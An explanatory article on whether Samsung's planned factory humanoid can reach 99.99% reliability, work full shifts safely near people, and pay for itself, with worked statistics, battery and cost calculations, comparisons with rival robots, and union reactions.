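If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough faultless attempts to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, n is about 30,000 attempts. At 30 seconds each, they take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts.

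| Attempts without a failure | Time at 30 seconds each | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 63% |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 14% |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 3% |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 250 hours | 0.01% |

If the robot fails once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 attempts in total to draw the same conclusion. With two failures it takes about 63,000.

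The test is also hard to pass for a robot that is only just good enough. A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. One that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A manufacturer that wants to pass on the first try therefore needs a robot far more reliable than the customer requires.

Ten identical robots could finish the test in 25 hours, but that is too short to reveal slow wear. The attempts also have to resemble normal production. A robot that has picked the same part from the same tray 30,000 times may still fail when a supplier delivers parts with a slightly shinier finish.

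Software updates also complicate testing. Bae said that robots keep learning from the tasks they perform after a factory installs them, and Samsung SDS is building a system to feed factory data back into their training. A retrained neural network may be better on average but fail at something the old one did well, so the 30,000 attempts are, strictly, evidence only about the old version. A factory would probably accept a shorter test after a small update, but it would be relying on judgement as well as statistics.

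For Samsung, testing could take more robot time than training. Hauser also leads the Robotics Intelligence Lab at Samsung Research America. *SamsungElectronics Expands Its U.S. Humanoid Robot Hub* (Shin, 2026) reports that he wants the lab to match the best research results this year with less than 100 hours of real robot data. If it succeeds, a 250-hour test of a single skill would take at least two and a half times as long as recording the data. Hauser has also written on social media that existing general-purpose robot models are not enough on their own.

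### Recovery, repairs and speed

A robot can get from 99% to 99.99% without becoming any more skilful if it notices its failures and tries again. Suppose it fails one attempt in 100, always notices, and succeeds at the second try 99% of the time. Both tries then fail in only

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of cases, or 1 in 10,000. The extra tries add an average of only 0.3 seconds per task.

Retrying works only if the robot detects nearly all its failures. If it misses one in ten, 0.1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake, and its overall success rate can't exceed about 99.9%, however good its second tries are. Undetected mistakes are often the worst kind. For example, a loose connector inside a phone may not cause trouble until a customer drops the phone. A second try also doesn't help if the first one broke the part.

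Samsung companies are working on at least two ways to detect errors. Shin reports that Samsung SDS's American arm is developing AI to detect wrong movements in live video of humanoids at work. One group in Hauser's lab works on handling objects with both vision and touch. With touch, a robot could detect that a thread hasn't caught even when its fingers hide the thread from the camera.

If the robot can't recover by itself, the time a person takes to restart it matters as much as the number of failures. According to The Robot Report, factories that use conventional robots commonly have many stops that staff fix within ten minutes and far fewer that take one to three hours. A 99% robot that works for 50 minutes on average and then stops for ten loses a sixth of its time. A 99.9% robot with the same ten-minute stops loses about 2%. But a 99.99% robot that needs a three-hour repair after each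 failure loses about 3.5%, so it does less work than the 99.9% robot, which fails ten times as often.

When the robot stops, other people may have to stop as well. If a ten-minute stop holds up 20 workers farther along the line, the factory loses more than three hours of labour. It can protect them with a buffer, a small stock of finished parts between the robot and the next worker. If the line uses one part every 30 seconds, 20 parts cover a ten-minute stop. Afterwards the robot has to work faster than the line to refill the buffer, which it can't do if it can only just keep up.

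Bae's team similarly lists resilience among its six conditions for robots in factories. A failure must not halt the whole process, and work must quickly return to normal. Samsung SDS is developing software that will assign tasks to robots of different makes and analyse the error logs when a task fails.

Cycle time also limits how much reliability is worth. Makers can often make a robot more reliable by slowing it down, but it then makes fewer parts. A robot that takes 60 seconds per part and never fails makes 480 parts in a shift. The 99% robot, which takes 30 seconds per part and loses a sixth of its time, makes about 790 good ones. On a line that needs a part every 30 seconds, the factory would have to buy two of the slower robots.

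### When is less than 99.99% enough?

People who sell robots disagree about how reliable they must be. Ken Macken, who runs an automation company, told Robotics & Automation News that the tasks manufacturers want to automate are surprisingly basic but require 100% reliability, which no machine achieves. *Formic's 99.98% Rule*, based on an interview with Saman Farid, the founder of a company that rents robots to factories, sets a limit of about one failure in 5,000. Farid also says that ten minutes of unexpected downtime is enough to lose a customer for good. That sounds like a salesman's exaggeration, since factories put up with stops of that length from other machines.

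Nomagic, which makes robots that pick goods in warehouses, asks for 99.9% reliability. It calculates that a robot making 600 picks an hour with a 5% failure rate fails 30 times an hour, so a person has to follow it and clean up. At 99.9%, the same robot fails about five times in an eight-hour shift. That failure rate is ten times what Hauser's standard allows, but a failed pick usually does little harm, because the item stays in its bin and someone can pick it later.

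None of these figures comes with data on what failures cost a real factory. They are best read as rules of thumb for different jobs. For a given job, the buyer can compare

failure cost per shift = attempts × failure rate × average cost of a failure

with what the robot saves. With 960 attempts at 99%, failures that cost 50 cents each add up to less than $5 a shift. If each one scraps a $200 component, the cost is about $1,900, more than the wages of the worker the robot replaces. At 99.99% it falls to about $19.

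Samsung's robot could therefore start with a job in which mistakes do little damage and are easy to notice, such as moving trays between machines. Using it to fit parts inside phones would be much harder to justify at the same success rate. Factories already inspect finished products because people make mistakes, and those inspections would catch some of the robot's mistakes too.

Buyers seem to have made a similar choice already. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research on HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. A robot that greets visitors can make a mistake, such as dropping a leaflet, without stopping a production line. Shipments also depend on price and fashion, so they are only indirect evidence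 about reliability.

### What have humanoids achieved at work?

The American company Figure published one of the most detailed accounts in November 2025, after its Figure 02 robots had worked at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture for welding. By Figure's own count, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

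Figure's targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of more than 99% of parts in each shift, and no human interventions. It did not report how many times people stepped in. The other numbers imply three parts per car. At three parts every 84 seconds, the robots could have loaded about 160,000 parts in 1,250 hours, so they apparently spent much of that time waiting or stopped. A placement rate of exactly 99% would have meant 900 misplaced parts. Figure also said the forearm, which contains much of the wiring and machinery for the wrist and hand, broke down most often.

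In the same month Agility Robotics, another American company, announced that its Digit humanoids had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where they had been working commercially since mid-2024. Over some 350 working days, that is fewer than 300 totes a day, a pace one person could easily match. The total shows that a customer kept using the robots for well over a year, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

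Comparisons with human workers are rarer. UBTech, a Chinese maker, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. SAIC-GM Powertrain put its own humanoid at 80%.

| Robot and site | Work done | Speed | Failures or interventions | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
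| Figure 02, BMW | Over 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours | Target of 84 seconds per cycle | Target of over 99% correct, number of interventions not given | Figure |
| Digit, GXO | Over 100,000 totes | Not given | Not given | Agility |
| Walker S2, several factories | Not given | 30 to 50% of a person's output | Not given | UBTech |
| Humanoid at SAIC-GM Powertrain | Over 1,000 cells per shift | 80% of a person's output | Not given | SAIC-GM Powertrain |

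Three of the four sets of figures come from the robot's maker. The fourth comes from a customer, which has less reason to overstate the robot's performance but may still want its investment to look wise. None of the four sets supports a claim of 99.99%. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt whether humanoids will deliver the efficiency gains their supporters promise, and the figures published so far are little reason to dismiss that doubt.

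Samsung's affiliates have run trials with robots from other companies. Samsung SDS (2026) tested a general-purpose robot from the American start-up Walden Robotics at sites of Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes electronic components, and SEMES, which makes chipmaking equipment. The tasks included handling parts and replacing consumables. Samsung SDS also tested robots from another start-up, RoboForce, at shipyards and industrial plant construction sites, and a third company's hand technology in high-precision work of the kind Samsung Display needs.

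Samsung SDS concluded that all these uses were feasible, but its announcement gives no success rates, operating hours or counts of human interventions. "Feasible" may mean only that a robot did the task a few times. The company says it will next do further testing at the affiliates' sites. The trials so far did not involve Samsung Electronics' humanoid, so they are evidence of demand within the group but provide little information about the prototype.

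HumanoidMegaHub also ran a headline in December about RoboForce reaching 99.9% success, without giving the task or the number of attempts in the headline. RoboForce would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. At 30 seconds per attempt, that would take 25 hours.

### What can visitors to CES check?

Companies were putting humanoids on show long before CES. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, Westinghouse presented Elektro, a seven-foot robot that walked, smoked and chatted with the audience. Steve LeVine writes in The Information that Elektro's speech came from a record inside its body, and that Toyota's and Tesla's humanoids also still needed a "hidden hand".

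In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and talked to guests at an event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg later reported that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions. The event was reasonable evidence that the robots could stay upright in a crowd and hold a cup, but not that their software could tend a bar.

The most useful question about Samsung's demonstration is whether a person is controlling the robot, and for which parts. "Autonomous" can cover several arrangements. For example, an operator may step in only when the robot gets stuck, or may choose each object while the software moves the fingers. A clear answer from Samsung would be more useful than guessing, because an operator can be in another building and smooth movement looks the same either way.

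Some remote help is acceptable in a factory. Shin reports that Walden supports its robots by remote control when necessary. If a robot needs help every 50 minutes and each call takes two minutes, one operator could in theory look after about 25 robots, though fewer in practice because calls would overlap. If the operator has to guide every movement, the factory still needs one worker per robot and must also pay for the robot.

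An unfamiliar setup is a good test of whether the robot has learned a skill or only a routine. A visitor could ask to hand it a bulb of a different shape, or to move the socket by ten centimetres before it starts. This test works only if the robot is autonomous, because a human operator can easily adapt to such changes and would make a teleoperated robot look especially clever.

Speed is easier to judge. Companies often speed up their videos, which a clock or a person walking in the background can reveal, but they can't speed up a live demonstration. Visitors can time the robot from when it reaches for the bulb to when the light comes on. A person takes perhaps 10 or 15 seconds. If the robot takes two minutes, a factory would need several robots to replace one worker, however skilful their fingers are.

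Editing can hide failures as well as slowness. A robot that succeeds only one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes, and the company can publish only that take. Live demonstrations are harder to cherry-pick, but a few good runs still prove little. A robot with an 80% success rate has about an even chance of getting through three demonstrations without a mistake.

In June 2025 Figure published an uncut, hour-long video of its robot turning packages on a conveyor so that a scanner could read their barcodes. The company reported that the robot took about 4 seconds per package and placed the barcode correctly about 95% of the time. That works out to almost 900 packages and around 45 mistakes in the hour, which viewers could check by counting. The success rate was far below Hauser's 99.99%, but the video is better evidence of what the robot could do than a flawless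 ten-second clip.

Even a robot that performs well in a demonstration can be years away from regular work. Hyundai presented its new Atlas at CES in January 2026, and Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reported at the time that the robot would start work in the company's factories in 2028.

Samsung could provide better evidence than a few polished runs by repeating one task throughout the show and displaying the number of attempts and failures beside the robot. If the robot screwed in a bulb every two minutes for eight hours on each of the four days, it would make 960 attempts. If it never failed, visitors could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. That would be an extraordinary result for a robot hand, but the upper limit would still be about 30 times the failure rate Hauser says a factory will accept.

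## Can a humanoid work a full shift, and safely near people?

Even a humanoid that makes no mistakes has to stop when its battery runs down. The most detailed account of the Samsung robot's battery comes from the trade publication TheElec, and Samsung has not confirmed it. As relayed in Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026), the robot runs for two to four hours on its two removable packs, then goes to a dock and swaps them for charged ones. *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* (Shaik, 2026) says the swap takes ten minutes.

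The battery figures are at least consistent with one another. Each pack reportedly contains about 40 cylindrical lithium-ion cells, 21 mm wide and 70 mm long, with a capacity of 5 ampere-hours. At a typical 3.6 volts, a cell stores 18 watt-hours (Wh), so a pack stores 720 Wh and the pair 1.44 kWh. The average power is the energy divided by the running time:

1,440 Wh ÷ 4 h = 360 W, or 1,440 Wh ÷ 2 h = 720 W.

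The figure for Atlas is similar. TheElec also reported that Boston Dynamics' robot uses 70 cells of the same size and capacity, about 1.3 kWh in total, according to 凤凰网科技's *波士顿动力Atlas电池方案曝光* (2026). That is an average of 325 W over its four-hour running time, or 650 W over the two hours it lasts with heavy lifting. The true averages are probably a little lower, because the robot has to keep some charge to reach the dock.

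Very little of this energy goes into lifting. Raising a 30 kg part by one metre every 30 seconds takes only about 10 W in theory. The rest powers the computer and sensors, moves the robot's own limbs or is lost as heat in the motors, especially during heavy work. Power demand is also uneven. Hawkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*, notes that a battery small enough for the torso must deliver short bursts of power to dozens of joint motors while also running the computer.

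### Does a ten-minute swap allow 24-hour work?

The robot has to stop for ten minutes to swap batteries, although Ubergizmo describes the result as "uninterrupted multi-shift labor". It is available for 240 of every 250 minutes (96%) if a charge lasts four hours, and 120 of every 130 (92%) if a charge lasts two. Over a full day, it spends about one hour to nearly two hours changing batteries, and longer if the ten minutes don't include the trip to the dock.

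Many factories could accept these interruptions. On a line that needs a part every 30 seconds, the robot would have to average 27.7 to 28.8 seconds per part to make up for the swaps, and the 20-part buffer described earlier would cover each stop. A factory could also buy 13 robots to do the work of 12.

Samsung seems to be aiming for round-the-clock operation. In October, 每日经济新闻's *24小时不停歇工作的机器人，要来了？* (2026) reported that the RX unit was testing a robot for 24-hour use at its Seoul campus, where it carried goods and did other repetitive work. An unnamed industry source said that employees of Samsung and its partner companies were checking the robot in three shifts, which suggests that any overnight operation is still supervised.

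According to the article, Samsung will probably use hot swapping, which means changing a battery without switching the system off. With two packs, one can power the robot while it replaces the other. The robot can't do other work during the swap because it needs its hands. For a job at a single bench, a power cable from the ceiling would remove the need for battery swaps.

Rival makers advertise shorter stops or longer running times. Boston Dynamics says Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes. *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) reports that UBTech launched the Walker S3 on 29 November with two batteries, which the company says can be swapped in 30 seconds. The Chinese company Galbot says its S1 can run for eight hours and change its own battery. TechRepublic's *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* cautions that Galbot's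 promise of continuous operation is a manufacturer's claim. The S1 also has a wheeled base, which can carry a heavier battery.

| Robot | Running time per charge | Swap time | Time available for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (reported) | 2 to 4 hours | 10 minutes | 92 to 96% |
| Atlas | 2 to 4 hours | 3 minutes | 98 to 99% |
| Walker S3 | Not given | 30 seconds | 99.6% if it swaps every 2 hours |
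| Galbot S1 | Up to 8 hours | Not given | 98% if a swap takes 10 minutes |

These percentages don't include breakdowns, which can matter more. A robot that loses a sixth of its time to failures, as in the earlier example with a 99% success rate, would be available for only about 80% of the day even with a four-hour battery.

### How many packs would continuous work need?

A robot that works continuously needs a charged pair of packs ready every time it reaches the dock. None of the reports gives a charging time for Samsung's packs. Atlas's battery takes 90 minutes to charge, and UBTech's earlier Walker S2 needs up to 90 minutes, according to heise online's *Working 24/7*, so 90 minutes is a reasonable guess for Samsung's. One pair could then charge while the robot uses the other, so each robot would need four packs. If charging took three hours and the robot ran for only two, it would need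 six packs.

A large fleet can share its spares:

spare pairs per robot = charging time ÷ (running time + swap time).

With a two-hour running time, this gives 1.5 ÷ 2.17 ≈ 0.69 spare pairs per robot. A hundred robots would need 69 spare pairs, which makes 338 packs including the 200 they carry. With a four-hour running time, they would need 272 packs, again including those they carry. On average, four to eight robots would be at a dock, and the factory's operator would want some extra docks and packs for times when many robots run low together.

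One robot would use about 8 to 16 kWh of electricity a day, which costs a dollar or two at typical industrial prices. Battery wear is the larger expense. UBTech rates each Walker S3 battery for 3,000 charges. If Samsung's packs lasted as long, a robot working continuously and alternating between two pairs would wear them out in about a year and a half if each charge ran it for two hours, or nearly three years if each ran it for four. Many high-energy cells are rated for 1,000 charges or fewer, which would cut those times to about six months and one year at most.

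### What would solid-state batteries change?

In an ordinary lithium-ion cell, ions move between the electrodes through a flammable liquid electrolyte. A solid-state cell has a solid electrolyte, which makes it less likely to catch fire and can allow it to store more energy in the same space. Samsung SDI, which Korean media also name as a supplier for Atlas, showed SolidStack, a prototype solid-state battery for robots, in March 2026. An executive said that solid-state cells could extend a robot's operating time to as much as eight hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDI* (2026).

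Eight hours would be hard to reach by changing the cells alone. At 325 W, Atlas would need 2.6 kWh, twice its present capacity. Its cylindrical cells store about 740 Wh per litre, and Samsung SDI's long-standing target for solid-state car batteries is 900. Flat cells also pack without the gaps that cylinders leave, which saves roughly another 10%. Together, these gains would extend the runtime from four hours to a little over five. The remaining hours would have to come from a larger battery, a more efficient robot or safer cells that need less protective casing.

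The cost may be a bigger obstacle. SK On, another Korean battery maker, says solid-state robot batteries must justify a fourfold increase in manufacturing cost (Amir, 2026, *The 8-Hour challenge*). A longer running time saves little time for a robot that changes its own batteries. If each swap takes ten minutes, extending the running time from four hours to eight raises availability from 96% to 98%. iNews24 points out that longer running times also reduce the number of swaps and chargers, but a fleet of 100 robots would need only about 13% fewer packs. Fire safety is a better reason to pay more, since a humanoid may fall on its battery beside a worker.

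The new cells will almost certainly come too late for CES 2027. Samsung SDI began sending customers samples of its cells for humanoids in September 2026 and aims to mass-produce them in the second half of 2027 (황, 2026, *삼성SDI "휴머노이드용 전고체 배터리, 내년 하반기 양산 목표"*).

Faster charging could be cheaper than swapping packs because the robot would need no spares. iNews24 also describes a Samsung SDI cell, mainly for power tools, that charges to 80% in ten minutes. A robot with such cells could recharge in the time Samsung's robot reportedly takes to swap packs. However, cells built for high power usually store less energy, so the robot would have to stop more often.

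### Why is a balancing robot a special hazard?

Factories make most machines safe by stopping them. When someone presses the emergency stop on a fixed robot arm, the controller cuts power to the motors, either at once or after braking, and the brakes hold the arm in place. The same stop can make a two-legged robot collapse, because it needs power to balance. Locking its joints with brakes doesn't prevent a fall, because a robot that freezes halfway through a step tips over.

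A falling humanoid can do serious harm. A stiff pole with Atlas's height and weight, 1.9 m and 90 kg, would release about 840 joules as it toppled, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 8.5 m. Its top would hit the floor at about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). A real robot bends and would probably land more slowly, but even lying still it could press on a person with its full weight of nearly 900 newtons. The guidance for robots that may touch people limits steady force on the chest to 140 newtons. Robots usually meet such limits by moving their arms more slowly, but that wouldn't reduce the force from a fallen robot's weight.

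Engineers can have the robot crouch or sit before its power goes off. Crouching takes perhaps a second or two and depends on the same motors, sensors and software that may have caused the emergency. If one of Samsung's two battery packs failed, the other might still power a controlled crouch, though none of the reports mentions such a function.

Whether Samsung faces this problem at CES depends on which robot it brings. 每日经济新闻 describes the machine in the 24-hour tests as two-legged, the clearest report so far that Samsung has a walking prototype. But the newspaper also says Samsung was considering several candidates for the show.

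### The rules in late 2026

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one on the robot and one on its installation and use in a workplace. ISO published new editions of both in 2025, with guidance on robots that share a space with people. A manufacturer can apply much of this to a humanoid's arms and controls, but the standard was written mainly for arms that stay upright when they stop.

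ISO 25785-1, the standard for balancing robots, is meant to fill that gap. It was still a committee draft in June and would normally have to pass a wider international vote before publication, so Samsung will almost certainly present its robot before the standard is finished.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, eleven days after CES closes. It applies to machines that a company builds for its own factories as well as those it sells, so it would cover a humanoid that Samsung used in one of its European plants. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not create a dangerous situation. The regulation doesn't ban legged robots, but with no finished standard to follow, the maker would have to show how it controls the risk.

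The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain safety systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This could affect a robot that relies on a neural network to detect people, though it is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before the robot enters service.

South Korea's rules matter most at first because Samsung is preparing its pilot line in Gumi. Korean workplace safety rules generally require a fence at least 1.8 m high around an industrial robot that could injure workers. The labour ministry can waive the fence if it accepts that the robot meets a Korean or international safety standard. While no such standard exists for balancing robots, Samsung may find it hard to get a waiver for a legged humanoid. A waiver should be easier to get for a wheeled humanoid that stays upright without power.

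### Keeping people at a distance

Early users have mostly kept humanoids and people apart. Agility's Digit, for example, began its commercial warehouse work in a separate cell. A fence or a light barrier at the entrance is simple and reliable, but it takes up floor space and keeps the humanoid from taking over a workstation between two people.

Boston Dynamics lists "fenceless guarding" and human detection among Atlas's features. In such a system, sensors slow or stop the robot when someone comes near. The sales sheet gives no distance, but a rough calculation shows how much room a falling robot might need. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot walks at 1 m/s, needs 0.2 seconds to detect the person and takes another 0.5 seconds to stop:

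- the person covers 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.1 m
- the robot covers about 0.2 m before it starts to brake and 0.25 m while braking
- the robot may then fall over, which adds its height of 1.9 m.

The total is about 3.5 m, slightly more than the three metres Brooks recommends. For a wheeled robot that can't tip over, the last figure would be the reach of its arms, perhaps 0.8 m, and the total would be about 2.4 m. Both distances are greater than the space between neighbouring workers on many assembly lines.

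A robot also loses working time when it stops for people. If someone enters the zone ten times an hour and the robot pauses for 20 seconds each time, it loses 5.6% of its time, more than it would lose to ten-minute battery swaps every four hours. A humanoid would get closest to continuous work in a closed area or on a night shift with few people around. Changing its own batteries has the added benefit there that nobody has to enter the area every few hours to do it.

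## What does Samsung plan for its factories, and what would it mean for workers?

Samsung wants its factories to run with far fewer human decisions. Under its "AI-Driven Factories" plan, announced in March 2026, AI agents would help plan production, check quality, schedule repairs and direct deliveries at all its plants by 2030. Samsung would also simulate production on digital twins, which are computer models of real factories.

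Robots would do much of the physical work. Samsung lists operating robots to run lines and look after equipment, logistics robots to carry materials, and assembly robots for precise tasks. It would also send robots to check for hazards in places that are dangerous or hard for people to reach. The company says it is "progressively introducing" humanoid and task-specialised robots, but it gives no numbers and doesn't say which jobs the humanoids would do. The 2030 deadline applies to the factories as a whole, so Samsung could meet it with better software, conventional robots and very few humanoids.

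Samsung should start testing humanoids in 2027 at the DX division's manufacturing and logistics sites, according to 이's Newsway article. Newspim puts the tests in the second half of the year. If they start in July, Samsung will have three and a half years to reach its 2030 target. 박 expects a firmer schedule after CES.

Samsung's chip division, DS, has set up its own robotics team under vice president Lee Seok-won to automate the tasks in its plants that are still done by hand, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) reported that in March Song Yong-ho, head of the division's AI centre, presented a vision of a chip factory run by AI and humanoids. It is unclear whether the chip plants would use the RX unit's robot or buy another.

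### Own factories first, homes last

At CES in January 2026, TM Roh said Samsung would first use robots to automate its own plants, then sell them to other businesses and finally to consumers, according to IANS's *Samsung Electronics’ robotics capabilities to prioritise manufacturing automation* (2026). At the shareholders' meeting in March, Roh said the first humanoids would collect data on production lines, which Samsung would use to develop more intelligent, multipurpose models, Financial News reported. In AsiaOne's report, Kris Hauser called household chores and help for older people longer-term ambitions.

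This order makes technical sense because Samsung controls its own plants and can keep an engineer near the robot. A home has stairs, children and pets, and no engineer to restart the robot if it stops.

Samsung will be a forgiving first customer because Roh runs both the RX unit and the division whose factories will test the robot. He can keep using a robot that an outside buyer would return. A sale to another manufacturer would be better evidence that the robot is worth its price.

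### What Samsung plans to build in Gumi

Samsung announced its plans for Gumi in stages over the summer of 2026.

| Date | Plan for Gumi | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June | A humanoid production line | No separate sum |
| 3 July | Mass-production lines for humanoids and "physical AI", and an AI data centre | 19 trillion won (about $13 billion) |
| 30 July | A pilot line for robots and a data factory | No sum given |

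The first entry comes from Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a notice to investors. The line is part of a plan to invest about 2,450 trillion won ($1.7 trillion) in South Korea between 2026 and 2040, including about 2,100 trillion won for chips. In the notice, Samsung gives no opening date for the line and warns that the whole plan may change with market conditions.

Roh announced the 19 trillion won at a government event attended by President Lee Jae-myung (Kong 2026, *Samsung's Noh Tae-moon*). The money comes from Samsung Electronics and Samsung SDS and also pays for the data centre, so only part of it is for a robot factory. Roh also asked the government for a special robotics zone and incentives to match those of Samsung's competitors, which suggests that the size of the project may depend partly on public support.

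Engineers use a pilot line to make a small number of products and find out which steps are slow or cause defects before they order equipment for mass production. Song calls the Gumi project a pilot production line for robots, so the line will probably build robots. But 박 calls it a "manufacturing pilot line", which could also mean a line where robots practise factory work. Samsung was still building the line in late November.

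*로봇 생산은 구미, 연산·관제는 SDS…삼성 휴머노이드 사업 밑그림* (이, 2026) reports that the data centre is not expected to start running until 2029, while Samsung SDS plans to launch its software for managing robots in 2027. Samsung will therefore have to use other computers to train its first factory humanoids.

### Which jobs still need fingers?

Machines already do much of the work in a phone factory. They place chips on circuit boards, cut metal frames and apply glue. People more often do the final assembly, in which they plug in flat cables, press batteries into place, peel off protective films, lay thin gaskets and look for scratches.

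Samsung seems to have these jobs in mind. The humanoid's intended tasks include lifting heavy objects, assembling parts precisely and inserting wires, according to *이재용, 취임 4주년 로봇 현장으로…휴머노이드 시연 참관* (황 and 박, 2026).

Connecting a flat cable shows why such work is hard to automate. A worker lifts the loose end, straightens it, lines up its connector with a socket on the circuit board and presses until it clicks. The metal contacts are often only 0.35 mm apart. Half a degree of play in a robot's knuckle can move the fingertip 0.7 mm, which would put the connector two contacts out of line. The robot also has to press hard enough to push the connector all the way in without breaking it.

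An industrial arm can repeat a movement to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, but that helps only if the cable is always in the same place, and a cable bends differently each time. Factories automate some connectors by adding cameras, a force sensor and a special gripper. But the next phone may have a different cable in a different position, which would make much of that equipment useless.

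Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, has found it hard to automate its factories. In 2011 its founder, Terry Gou, said it would have a million robots within three years. Five years later it had only tens of thousands, and it still employs hundreds of thousands of people.

### When would a humanoid pay for itself?

Samsung hasn't published a price for its robot, so the following example uses round numbers. It leaves out interest, training, testing and spoiled parts, all of which would make the robot more expensive.

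| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, including installation | $100,000 | Guess |
| Working life | 5 years | Guess |
| Upkeep and electricity | $15,000 a year | Guess, too low if the hands wear out quickly |
| Supervision | One technician for ten robots | Guess |
| Speed | 80% of a worker's | SAIC-GM Powertrain's figure for its humanoid |
| Scheduled hours | 6,000 a year | Three shifts on 250 days |
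| Time lost to stops and battery swaps | One sixth | Based on the earlier examples |
| Cost of a worker or technician in South Korea | $30 an hour | Rough estimate, including benefits |
| Cost of a worker or technician in Vietnam | $3 an hour | Rough estimate, including benefits |

The robot works 5,000 hours a year at 80% of a person's speed, so it does 4,000 hours' worth of human work. That equals two full-time jobs. The technician spends 600 hours a year on each robot, which costs $18,000 in South Korea and $1,800 in Vietnam. The cost of replacing one hour of human work is

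(price ÷ life + upkeep + supervision) ÷ hours of work replaced.

For South Korea, this gives ($20,000 + $15,000 + $18,000) ÷ 4,000 ≈ $13, less than half the cost of a worker. The factory saves $67,000 a year and recovers the purchase price in about 14 months.

In Vietnam, the robot costs about $9 for each hour of work it replaces, three times as much as a worker. The factory would lose money even if the robot were free, because upkeep alone costs more than the $12,000 a year it saves in wages. Under these assumptions, a humanoid pays for itself only where a worker costs more than about $10 an hour.

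Samsung makes around half of its phones in Vietnam, where it employs about 90,000 people. Humanoids are unlikely to bring that work back to South Korea, since a robot in Gumi would still cost four times as much per hour of work as a worker in Vietnam.

The next table shows how the Korean result changes if one assumption at a time is twice as bad.

| Change | Saving per robot per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67,000 |
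| Upkeep costs $30,000 a year | $52,000 |
| One technician for five robots | $49,000 |
| The robot costs $200,000, or lasts only two and a half years | $47,000 |
| Scheduled hours fall to 3,000 | $16,000 |
| Wages fall to $15 an hour | $16,000 |
| Speed falls to 40% of a worker's | $7,000 |

Speed matters most, because a slow robot does less work but costs just as much to buy, maintain and supervise. The price matters less, at least for a robot that works three shifts. On a single shift, the same robot would only about break even.

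But some assumptions could be wrong by much more than a factor of two. If each technician can look after only two robots, the factory would lose $5,000 a year per robot, and if every robot needs its own technician, it would lose $95,000. Upkeep is also uncertain. If replacement parts cost nearly $100,000 a year, as 时代周报 reported for Tesla's robots, Samsung would lose about $18,000 a year per robot.

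### Would a fixed arm be cheaper?

Suppose an industrial arm and its safety fence cost $60,000 and last ten years. The gripper, feeder, fixture and programming for one task cost another $50,000. Upkeep is $5,000 a year, and one technician looks after 20 arms. The arm works 1.5 times as fast as a person and loses only 5% of its time, so it replaces 8,550 hours of human work a year.

| Who or what does the work | Cost per hour of human work, South Korea | Cost per hour of human work, Vietnam |
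|---|---|---|
| Worker | $30 | $3 |
| Humanoid | $13 | $9 |
| Arm, same task for five years | $3.50 | $2.60 |
| Arm, new task equipment every year | $8 | $7 |
| Arm, new task equipment every year, busy a third of the time | $25 | $22 |

When a robot arm can do one job all day for years, it is far cheaper than a humanoid and, even in Vietnam, slightly cheaper than a worker. But if the factory has to replace the task equipment every year, as it might for phones, the Vietnamese worker is cheaper, which helps explain why people still do so much of the assembly there.

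The humanoid is the cheapest of the three only in the last row's case, in South Korea. In that case, the job is too small to keep an arm busy, but a humanoid could do other jobs for the rest of the shift. This assumes that teaching the humanoid each new job costs little. If every job needs weeks of recordings and a 250-hour test, the humanoid loses much of its advantage.

### What have workers and unions said?

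Hyundai Motor's union objected to humanoids within weeks of the company's Atlas presentation at CES 2026. In a newsletter that January, it told members that not a single robot could enter their workplaces without an agreement between the union and management. It estimated that staffing one job around the clock takes three workers and costs 300 million won a year (about $208,000), while a robot needs only maintenance after purchase.

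In its calculation, the union leaves out supervision and assumes the robot works as fast as a person and hardly ever stops. In the example above, a humanoid replaces two workers instead of three and takes up a tenth of a technician's time on every shift. Still, the union is right that the savings could be large at Korean wages.

Hyundai's vice chair, Chang Jae-hoon, had argued at CES that the company would still need people to train and maintain the robots. President Lee partly sided with the company. He compared the technology to a huge oncoming cart that nobody can avoid, and urged people to adapt.

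Chang's argument is true, but 100 robots would still replace about 200 workers and create only about 30 technician jobs across three shifts, assuming one technician for every ten robots. Some of those workers could become technicians, but most would have to move to other work or retire without a successor.

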